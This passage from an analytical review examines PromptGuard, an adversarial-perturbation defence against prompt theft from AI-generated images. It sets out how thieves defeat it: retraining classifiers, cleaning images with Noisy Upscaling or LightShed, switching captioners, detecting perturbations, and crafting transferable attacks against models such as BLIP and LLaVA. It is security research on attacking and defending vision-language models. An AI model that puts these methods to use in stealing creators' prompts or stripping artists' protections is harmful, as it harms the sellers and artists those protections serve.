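The term ‖δ‖² is always positive, and x·δ averages about zero over many pictures if the pixel values are centred on their mean, as they usually are in training. So each protected image makes the old perturbation slightly less effective. The real classifier is far from linear, and the perturbations differ from picture to picture, but training affects it in a similar way by penalising weights that respond to the perturbation.

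The modifier scores fit this account. A classifier that ignores the perturbation loses the accidental help that PromptShield gave with the other modifiers, so it should do about as well as on clean images. The overlap did fall from 0.74 to 0.49, close to the original 0.43. The small excess may come from the extra training. A retrained classifier could also learn to treat traces of the perturbation as a sign that the prompt names an artist.

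The results for the pictures are less clear. The human rating regained 2.2 of the 2.6 points it had lost, but CLIP similarity regained only 0.02 of the 0.09 it had lost. The human rating rests on few raters and images, but CLIP similarity was a poor guide to the ratings throughout the study. PromptStealer with a different modifier classifier, Query2Label, scored 0.75 on CLIP similarity and 4.00 with the raters, while CLIP Interrogator scored 0.77 and only 2.95. People can therefore find pictures very alike even at a CLIP similarity of 0.73. Prompt similarity, which doesn't depend on raters or on the randomness of an image generator, returned to slightly above its undefended level. Retraining very probably undid most of the protection, though the data don't support a more precise estimate.

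To do this, a thief needs protected images with known prompts. The thief already has tens of thousands of prompts and their pictures from a public gallery, and can make protected versions by running PromptShield on those pictures, with full access to a classifier they trained themselves. The thief could also buy a hundred prompts, at about four dollars each, to get a hundred real protected showcases with their true modifiers.

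In practice, the seller would have to compute the perturbation on a stand-in for the thief's classifier. If the stand-in closely resembles that classifier, the thief can produce training images very similar to the seller's, but if it doesn't, the perturbation may not mislead the classifier in the first place.

Retraining has limits too. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained on weak adversarial examples does not resist stronger ones, so a better perturbation could still fool a classifier retrained on PromptShield's images. The seller could probably make one easily with the thief's new weights, as Carlini and Wagner did with the retrained digit classifier, but the thief has no reason to share those weights.

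### Cleaning the image

A thief who uses Prometheus may prefer to leave its public models unchanged and instead alter the picture until the perturbation stops working. This is simpler, and the thief can do it before giving the picture to any captioner. The best evidence comes from tools that artists use against style mimicry, in which a forger fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style.

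The three best-studied tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, all target image generators like Stable Diffusion. These generators have an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, and a denoiser that learns to remove noise from such arrays. Glaze and Mist perturb a picture so that the encoder's output corresponds to a different style. Anti-DreamBooth makes the denoiser's predictions as wrong as possible. Like PromptGuard, all three add a small, computed perturbation that has to survive whatever an attacker does to the file, though none of them is meant to mislead a captioner.

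Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested the three tools against a forger who cleans the pictures in one of four ways:

- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise and does nothing else.
- DiffPure adds noise and then has an image generator, in this case Stable Diffusion XL, remove it.
- Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then runs a model that enlarges pictures and sharpens their detail.
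- IMPRESS++ computes a cleaned picture by optimisation, with white-box access to the generator. It builds on IMPRESS, an earlier method that other researchers had designed to defeat Glaze.

DiffPure and Noisy Upscaling add noise to a picture, then pass it through a model trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The noise partly masks the perturbation, and the model redraws the fine detail based on what it learned from ordinary pictures, which do not contain such perturbations.

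Glaze's makers had already tested their tool against a similar procedure, in which the forger compresses the picture as a JPEG file before enlarging it, and reported that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the enlarging model magnified the JPEG artefacts. The model's developers had trained it on pictures with Gaussian noise, so Hönig and colleagues added noise instead of compressing the picture. This small change produced the most effective of the four methods.

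The main test covered ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each artist, then generated pictures for ten prompts per artist. Raters recruited online compared each picture with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. They chose the picture with the higher quality or, in a separate study, the one that better fitted the artist's style. Five people judged each pair. The forger's success rate is the share of votes for the picture made from protected art. At 50 per cent, the protection has no visible effect, and near zero it works almost perfectly. The table gives the rates for quality and style, in that order.

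| Forger's method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% | 12% / 22% |
| Gaussian noising | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% | 21% / 31% |
| DiffPure | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 27% / 31% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% | 32% / 29% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% | 45% / 44% |
| Best of the four for each picture | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% | 57% / 52% |

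Noisy Upscaling removed most of the protection, but the raters still preferred the pictures from unprotected art slightly more often. The last row overstates how badly the tools failed, because it compares the best of four attempts, as chosen by the raters, with a single attempt from unprotected art. The best of four would win more than half the time even if no method had any advantage. Still, a real forger can also make four attempts and keep the best, and so can a prompt thief, who can compare the results with the showcase.

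Results also varied widely between artists. With Noisy Upscaling against Glaze, the forger's success rate for quality ranged from 12 per cent for one artist to 56 per cent for two others. The rate tended to be low for artists whose style the generator imitated badly even from unprotected work. Artists cannot check beforehand which group they are in.

Most of the raters were probably not experts in art. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that the judgement of lay people still matters because they buy art.

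The result for Glaze without any cleaning suggests that a perturbation can fit one set-up too narrowly to work well on another. The original evaluation implied a success rate of at most 10 per cent for the forger by this measure. Hönig and colleagues got 22 and 31 per cent just by fine-tuning with a standard public script instead of the one that Glaze's makers had used. The two scripts differed in the library, the settings and apparently the version of Stable Diffusion, all of which a forger could have changed without knowing that Glaze existed.

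Glaze's makers have answered such findings several times. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected that the original IMPRESS had little effect for artists not famous enough for the generator to know their style already. Hönig and colleagues therefore chose both historical and contemporary artists, and Noisy Upscaling worked about equally well for the two groups, at 42.2 and 43.5 per cent respectively. Glaze 2.0 and a new version of Mist then came out. Noisy Upscaling still defeated both on one contemporary artist's work, though this was an informal check without raters. Glaze's makers next adjusted the tool specifically to resist Noisy Upscaling.

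*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) takes a more specialised approach, which relies on the fact that anyone can download the protection tools. Someone who runs such a tool on a clean picture has both versions, and the difference between them is the perturbation. With enough of these pairs, a model can learn to recognise perturbations and remove them from pictures whose clean version it has never seen. The project page divides the process into detecting the protection, learning what it looks like and removing it. In tests on Nightshade, a companion to Glaze that aims to corrupt models trained on protected pictures, LightShed recognised 99.98 per cent of the protected pictures and flagged none of the clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that a single model can recognise the perturbations of several tools.

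This near-perfect detection is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's success against every detector they tried, because they could adapt their attacks to detectors that already existed. Nightshade's makers could not have prepared for a detector that did not exist yet, and neither could the maker whose adversarial digits a detector caught 98.5 per cent of the time. Detection alone is also useful to a prompt thief, because it identifies the showcases whose captions need checking.

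Cleaning may no longer require a dedicated tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image-editing models remove protective perturbations when given a simple text instruction. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, this worked better than specialised attacks.

A prompt thief probably has an easier task than a forger. The forger's generator learns texture and brushwork from the cleaned pictures, so any damage to them can show in its output. The thief only needs a picture from which a captioner can recognise the subject and style. Cleaning could make some modifiers harder to recover, since "highly detailed" and "sharp focus" describe the fine detail that cleaning redraws. But the thief still has the original file and can run the ranking or the modifier classifier on both versions.

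### Waiting for a better model

The seller has to move first. Hönig and colleagues consider this disadvantage inherent in all such protections, and credit the argument to earlier work on facial recognition by Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. A simple inequality makes it precise. Let D(δ, m) measure how far the stolen prompt is from the true one when the seller adds perturbation δ and the thief uses method m, where a method includes both the captioner and any cleaning. The seller wants D to be large and the thief wants it to be small. Then

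max over δ of ( min over m of D(δ, m) ) ≤ min over m of ( max over δ of D(δ, m) )

On the left side of the inequality, the seller commits first and the thief picks the best reply, while on the right, the thief commits first and the seller computes a perturbation against that method. The inequality holds for any D because a thief who has seen the showcase can still use the method they would have committed to beforehand, and may find a better one.

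The seller's position gets worse over time because the thief can choose m from all the methods then available, and a downloaded model remains usable after a newer one comes out. As the list grows, the smallest D on it can fall but cannot rise. For example, Mist's makers tested it against DiffPure and reported that the protection held, but they did the cleaning with an old, low-resolution model. Hönig and colleagues got markedly better cleaning results using DiffPure with a newer model.

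The inequality does not give the size of the seller's disadvantage, which depends on how well perturbations carry over to methods that their maker has not seen. If some perturbation misled every captioner, including future ones, and survived every kind of cleaning, the two sides would be equal and going first would not disadvantage the seller. So the order of moves alone does not prove that protection must fail.

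Sellers can also update their images. Glaze's makers replied to Hönig and colleagues on the tool's website that artists know this is an ongoing battle and will protect their pictures again as better versions of the tool come out. Hönig and colleagues had pointed out that this does nothing for copies that people have already downloaded or an internet archive has kept. Replacing a showcase therefore helps a prompt seller against a thief who first visits the page afterwards, unless an older copy is easy to find, but not against someone who has been collecting showcases all along.

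### Whether raising the cost is enough

Glaze's makers say on its website that the tool is not a permanent solution, and in their reply to Hönig and colleagues they say that the effort is still worthwhile. On this view, a defence is useful if it makes copying slower or more troublesome, even if a determined person can get around it.

Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence should not count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it within 24 hours. This standard makes sense for a system that guards private data, but a four-dollar prompt would be more than adequately protected by a defence that took a day on a GPU cluster to break, since buying the prompt would be far cheaper. The known cleaning methods, however, cost far less than a day on a cluster. Noisy Upscaling uses public models,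 and all the tools it needs existed before the protections it defeats.

A prompt seller may also need protection for less time than an artist does. A style can support an artist for a whole career, but a prompt written for one image generator may lose much of its value when buyers move to the next. If a prompt makes most of its money in its first year, a defence that lasts a year is nearly as good as a permanent one. Waiting is then less of a threat, but a thief can still try cleaning or retraining on the first day.

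PromptGuard still offers protection against thieves who do not adapt. It cut the success rate of an unmodified Prometheus, by the SBERT criterion, from 62.5 to 27.8 per cent. If half of all thieves cleaned the image first, and cleaning restored the full rate for them, the average would be about 45 per cent. That would still be a worthwhile reduction for a defence that takes the seller a few minutes of computing. But the share of thieves who adapt is unlikely to stay at a half, because one skilled person could add a cleaning step to a shared tool, and people already share tools of this kind, such as CLIP Interrogator. Shen and colleagues also warn that a thief could quickly steal thousands of prompts and resell them elsewhere. Such a thief could spread the work of setting up a cleaning step or retraining a classifier over all those prompts, which would add almost no work per prompt.

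Hönig and colleagues object to the argument from cost mainly because a weak defence can do harm if people trust it. Artists who believe a tool protects them may publish work they would otherwise have kept back. Prompt sellers have less to lose in this way because they must publish at least one sample picture anyway, but they choose how many. When Shen and colleagues gave PromptStealer several pictures made from the same prompt and combined the modifiers it found, the similarity between stolen and true prompts rose from 0.70 to 0.77. A seller who trusts the perturbation and publishes a whole gallery could therefore be worse off than one who publishes a single unprotected picture.

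## What happened when the attacker changed the BLIP model

Replacing the captioner is simpler than retraining it or cleaning the image, and Zhao and colleagues tested this approach against PromptGuard. They computed the perturbation on a BLIP model with a ViT-Base encoder, as before, then ran Prometheus on the protected showcases using a BLIP model with a ViT-Large encoder. By the SBERT criterion, 67.9 per cent of the thefts succeeded, compared with 27.8 per cent when Prometheus used the ViT-Base model. The rate was also higher than the 62.5 per cent for unprotected showcases.

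| Showcases | Thief's captioner | CLIP score (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SBERT score | Successful thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | ViT-Base | 0.901 | 0.625 | 0.799 | 62.5% |
| PromptGuard, computed on ViT-Base | ViT-Base | 0.824 | 0.664 | 0.774 | 27.8% |
| PromptGuard, computed on ViT-Base | ViT-Large | 0.915 | 0.597 | 0.804 | 67.9% |

Nearly all of the fall in PromptGuard's loss had come from BLIP, so Zhao and colleagues changed that model. They apparently kept the same CLIP model, so the attacker still ranked modifiers with the model that the perturbation was meant to mislead. The attack recovered anyway, which is further evidence that the CLIP half of PromptGuard gave almost no protection.

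### What the switch costs

The attacker only has to download another public captioning model and load it in place of the first. This requires no training, gradients or protected images with known prompts, and the attacker does not need to know what the perturbation looks like or which tool made it. Switching models also leaves the image intact, whereas cleaning off the perturbation alters it.

In *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, Deng, Li and colleagues estimate that training PromptStealer takes about 53 hours on a rented GPU and costs about $95. By their estimate, captioning one picture with BLIP takes less than a second and costs less than a cent, and a description from GPT-4o costs about four cents.

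Even a thief who doesn't suspect a perturbation can run Prometheus twice on every showcase, once with each captioner, and keep the prompt whose picture is closer to the showcase. At two minutes per theft, this precaution takes little time.

### How a thief could notice the shield

Zhao and colleagues describe a thief who switches captioning models after realising that the seller has defended against the first one. The thief can check a single showcase by comparing the caption with the picture, but someone stealing thousands of prompts would want an automatic check.

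*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) presents a check for people who run captioning models and want to catch perturbed inputs, as the thief does here. The paper compares it with several simpler checks on 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed images, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of correct answers when BLIP was the captioner. The ranges cover two methods of making the perturbation.

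| What the check compares | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The caption and the image, using CLIP | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Captions from five different models | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| Captions of cropped versions of the image | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| The image and a new picture generated from the caption | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| The same, with randomly chosen generators and encoders | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Disagreement between captioners is a weak sign of an attack, probably because they also describe clean pictures differently. Using CLIP to compare the caption with the image is barely better than guessing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, likewise warn that a perturbed image can keep plausible similarities to text. Their detector measures an image's responses to a collection of general prompts. However, PromptGuard barely changes CLIP's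 embedding, so the CLIP comparison might detect a wrong BLIP caption more often than it did in these tests.

The best check feeds the caption to an image generator and measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated image and the original. In one set-up with BLIP, the similarity averaged 0.71 for clean images and about 0.5 for perturbed ones. The check took about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with fewer generation steps and slightly lower accuracy.

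Prometheus already does most of this. Before it tries any modifiers, it generates a picture from BLIP's caption and compares that picture with the showcase. For the unprotected marketplace showcases, pictures made from BLIP captions alone had an average CLIP score of 0.758, so a much lower score would be a reason to try another captioner.

PromptGuard may be harder to detect than the perturbations in the BLIP tests, because those pushed the caption towards an unrelated sentence and PromptGuard has no such target. The prompts stolen despite it were often nearly right, and a slightly wrong caption produces a picture that is only slightly off. However, *VALD* (2026) argues that even subtle disruptions become apparent in captions, and Fares and colleagues' check was right at least 95 per cent of the time on an untargeted perturbation against BLIP-2. The same check was right only about two-thirds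 of the time for MiniGPT-4, so results also depend on the captioner.

### Small shifts around the cut-off

The success rates in the experiment differ by up to 40 points, while the average SBERT scores differ by at most 0.030. The average score without a defence is almost exactly 0.8, the cut-off that Zhao and colleagues took from research on adversarial text.

Eight invented thefts show how much a small shift then matters.

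| | SBERT scores | Average | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.69, 0.76, 0.79, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 | 0.799 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Every score 0.025 lower | 0.665, 0.735, 0.765, 0.785, 0.795, 0.795, 0.815, 0.835 | 0.774 | 2 of 8 (25%) |

The averages match the real ones, and the success rates nearly do. Three prompts have dropped from just above the threshold to just below it.

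The real scores may be distributed differently. If PromptGuard had lowered a third of the scores by 0.075 and left the rest unchanged, the average would also have fallen by 0.025. Some sellers would then have got real protection, but most would have got none. Zhao and colleagues publish only averages, so readers cannot tell these cases apart.

The average and the success rate can move in opposite directions. On the same 24 showcases without a defence, Prometheus averaged 0.799 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 as its local generator and 0.814 with FLUX, but its success rate was lower with FLUX, at 58.3 per cent. With a third generator, the success rate fell to 54.2 per cent. Changing the generator alone therefore moved the success rate by up to eight points. The ViT-Large attack was only 5.4 points more successful than the undefended one, so this difference is no evidence that the perturbation helped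 the thief.

### What 24 showcases can show

For a success rate p measured on n showcases, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence and n = 24, the intervals are:

| Condition | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, ViT-Base | 62.5% | 43% to 79% |
| PromptGuard, ViT-Base | 27.8% | 14% to 48% |
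| PromptGuard, ViT-Large | 67.9% | 48% to 83% |

Three runs on the same showcase are not independent, so using n = 72 would make the intervals too narrow. Even n = 24 may be too high, because the showcases come from eight themes with three pictures each, and pictures in the same style are probably about equally hard to steal from.

The two differences also have wide intervals when the conditions are treated as separate samples. Switching captioners gained the thief 40 points, with an interval of about 14 to 66. The interval for the ViT-Large attack compared with the undefended one runs from 22 points worse to 32 points better. The switch clearly helped the thief, but it is unknown whether the thief ended up better or worse off than with no defence. Comparing the conditions showcase by showcase would give narrower intervals, since all three probably used the same pictures, but it would require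 the individual scores.

The figure of 67.9 per cent also does not fit the apparent number of thefts. Three runs on 24 showcases make 72 thefts, which fits the other rates in the defence experiments, but 48 successes out of 72 would give 66.7 per cent and 49 would give 68.1. Some rates in the paper's main comparison, such as 35.4 per cent, fit 48 thefts instead, so the number of runs may have varied, but 48 thefts could not give 67.9 per cent either. With 24 showcases per run, it would take at least seven runs to produce that figure.

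The cause could be a misprint, a few failed runs that Zhao and colleagues left out, or a different set of pictures. A misprint of a point or so would change nothing important, but using different pictures would be more serious because the results could no longer be compared fairly with those from the other two conditions.

### A better captioner or a failed perturbation

ViT-Large may write better captions than ViT-Base. Zhao and colleagues do not report how well Prometheus does with ViT-Large on unprotected showcases, so the 67.9 per cent could reflect both better captions and a perturbation that still does some harm.

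The LPIPS scores are weak evidence that the captioner did matter. Random noise raised LPIPS from 0.625 to 0.775, although it hardly changed the stolen prompts. LPIPS probably rose because Zhao and colleagues compared the new pictures with the noisy showcase, so the score partly measured the noise. If so, PromptGuard's perturbation should also raise LPIPS a little. But with ViT-Large, LPIPS was 0.597, lower than without any defence, as one would expect if the larger model gave better captions. With so few showcases, chance could also explain the lower score.

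PromptGuard probably lost most of its protection when the attacker switched from ViT-Base to ViT-Large, though a small part may have carried over. It lowered the average SBERT score by 0.025 with ViT-Base. If it did the same with ViT-Large, the score on unprotected showcases would have to be 0.829, which is 0.030 higher than with ViT-Base. In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed all the phrases that Prometheus extracts from its 400 captions, and the average fell by only 0.018. That test left the subject in place, and better captions would improve the subject too, but a gain of 0.030 from a larger encoder alone is hard to believe.

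Deng and colleagues ran each of their attacks on both unprotected and protected pictures, a comparison that is missing here. One of their defences perturbs the picture against a modifier classifier of the kind PromptStealer uses. With white-box access, it lowered the similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the stolen and true prompts from 0.69 to 0.61 for PromptStealer, while the score for BLIP stayed at 0.18 and that for GPT-4o went from 0.40 to 0.39. Each attack has its own unprotected score, so a difference in skill between captioners cannot explain the changes. However, the defence was weak even against its target, so there was little protection to transfer to the other attacks.

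Shen and colleagues tried to protect images from PromptStealer with a perturbation computed against CLIP Interrogator, and failed. This result is even harder to interpret, because they published no figures for it. The two models differ in much more than encoder size, since PromptStealer finds modifiers with a trained classifier instead of CLIP. The perturbation was also weaker, which may partly explain why it failed. Its mean squared error was 0.0002, a typical change of between three and four steps out of 255, compared with about seven steps for the version computed on PromptStealer.

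A seller who computes PromptGuard on ViT-Base gets little or no protection against a thief who uses ViT-Large. The experiment does not establish whether the perturbation stops working on ViT-Large or whether the larger model's better captions offset its effect. Zhao and colleagues write that adversarial examples transfer poorly across different BLIP models, but they tested only the switch from ViT-Base to ViT-Large, not the reverse or any other captioner.

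The following table shows the success rates for every combination of the two encoders, with half the entries missing.

| Perturbation computed on | Thief uses ViT-Base | Thief uses ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unprotected) | 62.5% | not reported |
| ViT-Base | 27.8% | 67.9% |
| ViT-Large | not reported | not reported |

Running ViT-Large on unprotected showcases is the most important missing test, because it would separate the quality of the captioner from the effect of the perturbation. Computing PromptGuard on ViT-Large and attacking with the same model would show whether the method can mislead that encoder. If it can't, the 67.9 per cent reflects ViT-Large being harder to mislead more than a failure of transfer. Attacking the same images with ViT-Base would test transfer in the opposite direction.

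At two minutes per theft, three runs on 24 showcases take about two and a half hours, so Zhao and colleagues could fill the three gaps on one GPU in a working day, not counting the time needed to compute the new perturbations. To test whether the thief really does better with the defence than without it, they would need far more showcases, about 1,200 in each condition, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.4 points between separate samples.

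## How well adversarial images carry over between captioning models

PromptGuard's failure against ViT-Large is a result for only one pair of captioners. Researchers have measured transfer between many other pairs, mostly on photographs and for other purposes, with results ranging from almost complete transfer to none. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the two models share an image encoder and on how specific the wrong output has to be. A seller needs only a wrong caption, which is the easiest goal, whereas some of the most striking failures of transfer come from attempts to make a model write a particular text.

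### Measuring transfer between captioners that already differ

Two captioners can describe the same picture correctly in quite different words. If a surrogate and a held-out model write different captions for a perturbed image, the perturbation may have failed to transfer, or the models may just word things differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, found a way to tell these apart. For a surrogate A, a held-out model B, a clean image x and a perturbation δ that makes A write a chosen caption t, they compute three similarities:

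- mis = s( A(x), B(x) ) compares the two models' captions of the clean image. This is the model mismatch.
- ori = s( B(x), B(x + δ) ) compares the held-out model's captions before and after the perturbation.
- tgt = s( t, B(x + δ) ) compares the chosen caption with the one the held-out model writes for the perturbed image.

Here s is any standard score for the similarity of two captions. A low ori means the perturbation changed B's caption, and a high tgt means it changed the caption toward t. Since A's caption of the perturbed image is exactly t, tgt also measures how similar the two models' captions of that image are. Even if the perturbation had the same effect on both models, they would probably word their captions differently, so mis is roughly the highest value tgt can reach.

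Chen and colleagues tested two captioners from 2015, Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell. Both use the convolutional network Inception-v3 as the image encoder, and both were trained on COCO. Show-Attend-and-Tell adds an attention mechanism and takes its features from an earlier layer. For each of 1,000 photographs, the researchers tried to alter the image so that Show-and-Tell would produce another photograph's caption word for word. They then gave the successful images to Show-Attend-and-Tell and scored the similarity between captions with BLEU-4, which is based on the runs of up to four words that two captions share. In the setting where the attack transferred best, Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions for the altered images scored 0.066 against its captions for the originals and 0.245 against the captions the attack was aiming for. The two models' captions for the same unaltered photograph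 scored 0.352 against each other.

They conclude that the perturbations transfer easily, because tgt is close to mis. It reaches about 70 per cent of mis on BLEU-4 and 84 per cent on ROUGE, another overlap score. However, even captions of unrelated pictures score above zero. If their BLEU-4 score is about 0.066, as it was for the captions before and after the perturbation, tgt covers about 63 per cent of the distance from that score to mis, which is still good transfer for such a demanding goal. In one example, the perturbation made Show-and-Tell describe a bathroom as "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show-Attend-and-Tell wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air".

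Adversarial images needed larger changes to transfer to another model than to fool Show-and-Tell alone. If the images were 299 by 299 pixels, the usual size for Inception-v3, fooling Show-and-Tell typically meant changing pixel values by about half a step on a scale of 0 to 255, while the best transfer took about five steps. Half the distortion used for the best transfer worked nearly as well, with a tgt of 0.240.

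The two encoders have the same design, and their weights differ because of fine-tuning. They are therefore much more similar than BLIP's ViT-Base and ViT-Large, so good transfer between them is weak evidence of whether PromptGuard would succeed.

A seller has no target caption, so tgt does not apply. The right comparison is between the held-out model's results on the clean image and on the perturbed one, which is the comparison missing from the PromptGuard experiment. The held-out model may also be unusually easy or hard to mislead, and a simple ratio corrects for that:

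retained effect = (drop in B's score when the maker used A) / (drop in B's score when the maker used B)

A ratio of 100 per cent means that a perturbation computed on another model does as much damage to B as one computed on B itself, and zero means that it does none. Researchers don't usually report this ratio, but two of the studies below give the numbers for it.

### Captioners that share an image encoder

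BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP usually have the same frozen EVA-CLIP encoder, so a perturbation that spoils the encoder's output should harm both. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, computed perturbations on that encoder and a matching text encoder, without using either captioner's language model. They apparently gave the same perturbed COCO photographs to both captioners. A caption passed if it was closer to one of the photograph's five human captions than to any other caption in the collection. With a budget of 8/255, the share of captions that passed fell from 32.3 to 1.4 per cent for BLIP-2 and from 37.8 to 1.9 per cent for InstructBLIP.

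Cui and colleagues present this as a white-box result because they had the encoder's weights. But anyone can download the encoder, so a seller can use it to compute a perturbation for several captioners at once. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, likewise point out that one perturbation is enough for all the tasks that rely on the same encoder. PromptGuard's objective moves embeddings, but they found that disrupting the encoder's attention, which determines how much each patch influences the others, works better against captioning than moving the final embedding.

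The most complete comparison of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP is in *QAVA*, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025). They computed perturbations on four versions of each model, with different language models. They tried to change the output of the Q-Former, which connects the encoder to the language model, as much as possible within a budget of 8/255. They then asked the models 50 questions about each of 32 images and scored the answers out of 100.

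Averaged over the four versions, BLIP-2 scored 54.5 on clean images, 24.5 on images perturbed against the same version and 23.3 on images perturbed against InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP scored 73.4 on clean images, 39.1 on images perturbed against the same version and 45.2 on images perturbed against BLIP-2. The transferred images therefore caused about 104 per cent of the direct attack's drop in score on BLIP-2 and 82 per cent on InstructBLIP. With only 32 images, the excess over 100 per cent is probably noise, but transfer was nearly complete in both directions.

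Zhang and colleagues tested captioning as well as question answering, using MiniGPT-4, which has the same kind of encoder and Q-Former as InstructBLIP. They measured the results with CIDEr, which scores a caption by the phrases it shares with human captions of the same image and gives more weight to distinctive ones. MiniGPT-4 scored 89.7 on clean images and between 12.9 and 18.0 on images perturbed against InstructBLIP, a loss of 80 to 86 per cent. One version of InstructBLIP lost 89 per cent on images perturbed against itself.

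The Q-Formers may explain part of the transfer, because InstructBLIP's began as a copy of BLIP-2's. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that a shared encoder alone is often enough, but the damage can still differ between captioners that share one. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026), a study of printed logos that mislead cameras, lists EVA-CLIP as the encoder of both InstructBLIP and a BLIP-2 with the language model Flan-T5-XL. Under one of the attacks tested, the captioning score on ordinary colour images fell by 14.6 points for InstructBLIP and 7.9 for BLIP-2. This is only indirect evidence, because a visible logo is a different kind of change from a faint perturbation.

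The BLIP-2 version that uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 has the same image encoder as LLaVA. A seller trying to mislead that version would therefore do better to craft the image against LLaVA's encoder than against the other BLIP-2 version's.

### Captioners with different encoders

The perturbations that ruined MiniGPT-4's captions did much less damage to LLaVA's. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA's CIDEr score fell from 116.9 to between 79.9 and 86.5, a loss of 26 to 32 per cent. Most of its captions probably still described the picture well enough for a thief to use, though random noise of the same size would probably have caused a smaller loss.

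Cui and colleagues tested transfer between the same two encoders in both directions. They asked each model to name the main object in a picture instead of captioning it, using COCO photographs and Food-101, a collection of pictures of 101 dishes. On COCO, with perturbations computed on CLIP at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 87.1 per cent for BLIP-2 and 89.3 per cent for InstructBLIP, each within about 1 per cent of the accuracy on clean images.

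On Food-101, the same kind of perturbation lowered BLIP-2's accuracy from 35.8 to 29.7 per cent. A perturbation computed on BLIP-2's own encoder lowered it to 1.1 per cent, so the transferred one retained about 18 per cent of the effect. For InstructBLIP the figure was about 14 per cent. The two datasets may differ because a slightly disturbed embedding can still be enough to recognise a dog but not to tell one dish from another. Prompts also depend on fine distinctions, such as a dog's breed or a painter's style, so a weak perturbation may hinder a thief more than the COCO results suggest.

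Transfer in the other direction was better. Perturbations computed on what Cui and colleagues call BLIP's encoder, presumably the EVA-CLIP encoder they used for BLIP-2, lowered LLaVA's accuracy on Food-101 from 31.8 to 17.2 per cent. Perturbations computed on LLaVA's own encoder lowered it to 5.0 per cent, so the transferred attack kept about 54 per cent of the effect. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also finds that transfer between vision-language models is asymmetric, in tests of matching images with texts. PromptGuard's designers tested only one direction, and a failure in one direction doesn't prove that transfer would fail in the other.

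A larger perturbation budget helps, but the one that Cui and colleagues tried made changes that were obvious to the eye, so a seller could not use it. At that budget of 0.2, or 51 steps out of 255, perturbations computed on CLIP lowered BLIP-2's accuracy on Food-101 to 20.3 per cent, which was still more than half of its original accuracy.

The usual surrogate for the original BLIP is ALBEF, an earlier vision-language model with a 12-layer ViT-B/16 encoder. In *OT-Attack*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on ALBEF with a budget of 2/255 and had BLIP caption 10,000 perturbed COCO photographs. Three attacks designed for vision-language models lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 on the clean photographs to 125.5, 116.0 and 112.6, a fall of about 16 per cent at most. With the same budget, Schlarmann and colleagues' white-box attack lowered LLaVA's caption score by about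 97 per cent. The captioners differ, but a gap that large suggests that moving to a different model weakened the attacks on BLIP more than the small budget did.

Methods built for transfer had an advantage here over the plain iterative method that PromptGuard uses. Han and colleagues tested the plain method on a different task, finding the right caption for a photograph in a fixed collection. They counted an attack as successful if the right caption no longer ranked first. Perturbations computed on ALBEF succeeded for 52.5 per cent of photographs on ALBEF but 3.1 per cent on TCL, although TCL has an encoder of the same size and design. They succeeded for 8.7 per cent on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

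Transfer success rates depend heavily on the set-up. On COCO, Han and colleagues report a 12.5 per cent success rate for the plain method from ALBEF to TCL. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports 33.8 per cent for the same method, models and dataset, and its perturbations were also more successful on ALBEF itself. The two studies probably used different settings. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the names of the models and the method match.

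### Making a captioner write a particular text

Making a captioner produce a chosen caption is harder than making it produce any wrong one, and attacks that attempt it succeed less often. Zhao, Pang and colleagues tried to make captioners describe ImageNet photographs with unrelated sentences from COCO. They generated a picture from each sentence, then perturbed the photograph so that its embedding on a surrogate model was close to that of the generated picture. The surrogates included CLIP and BLIP, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

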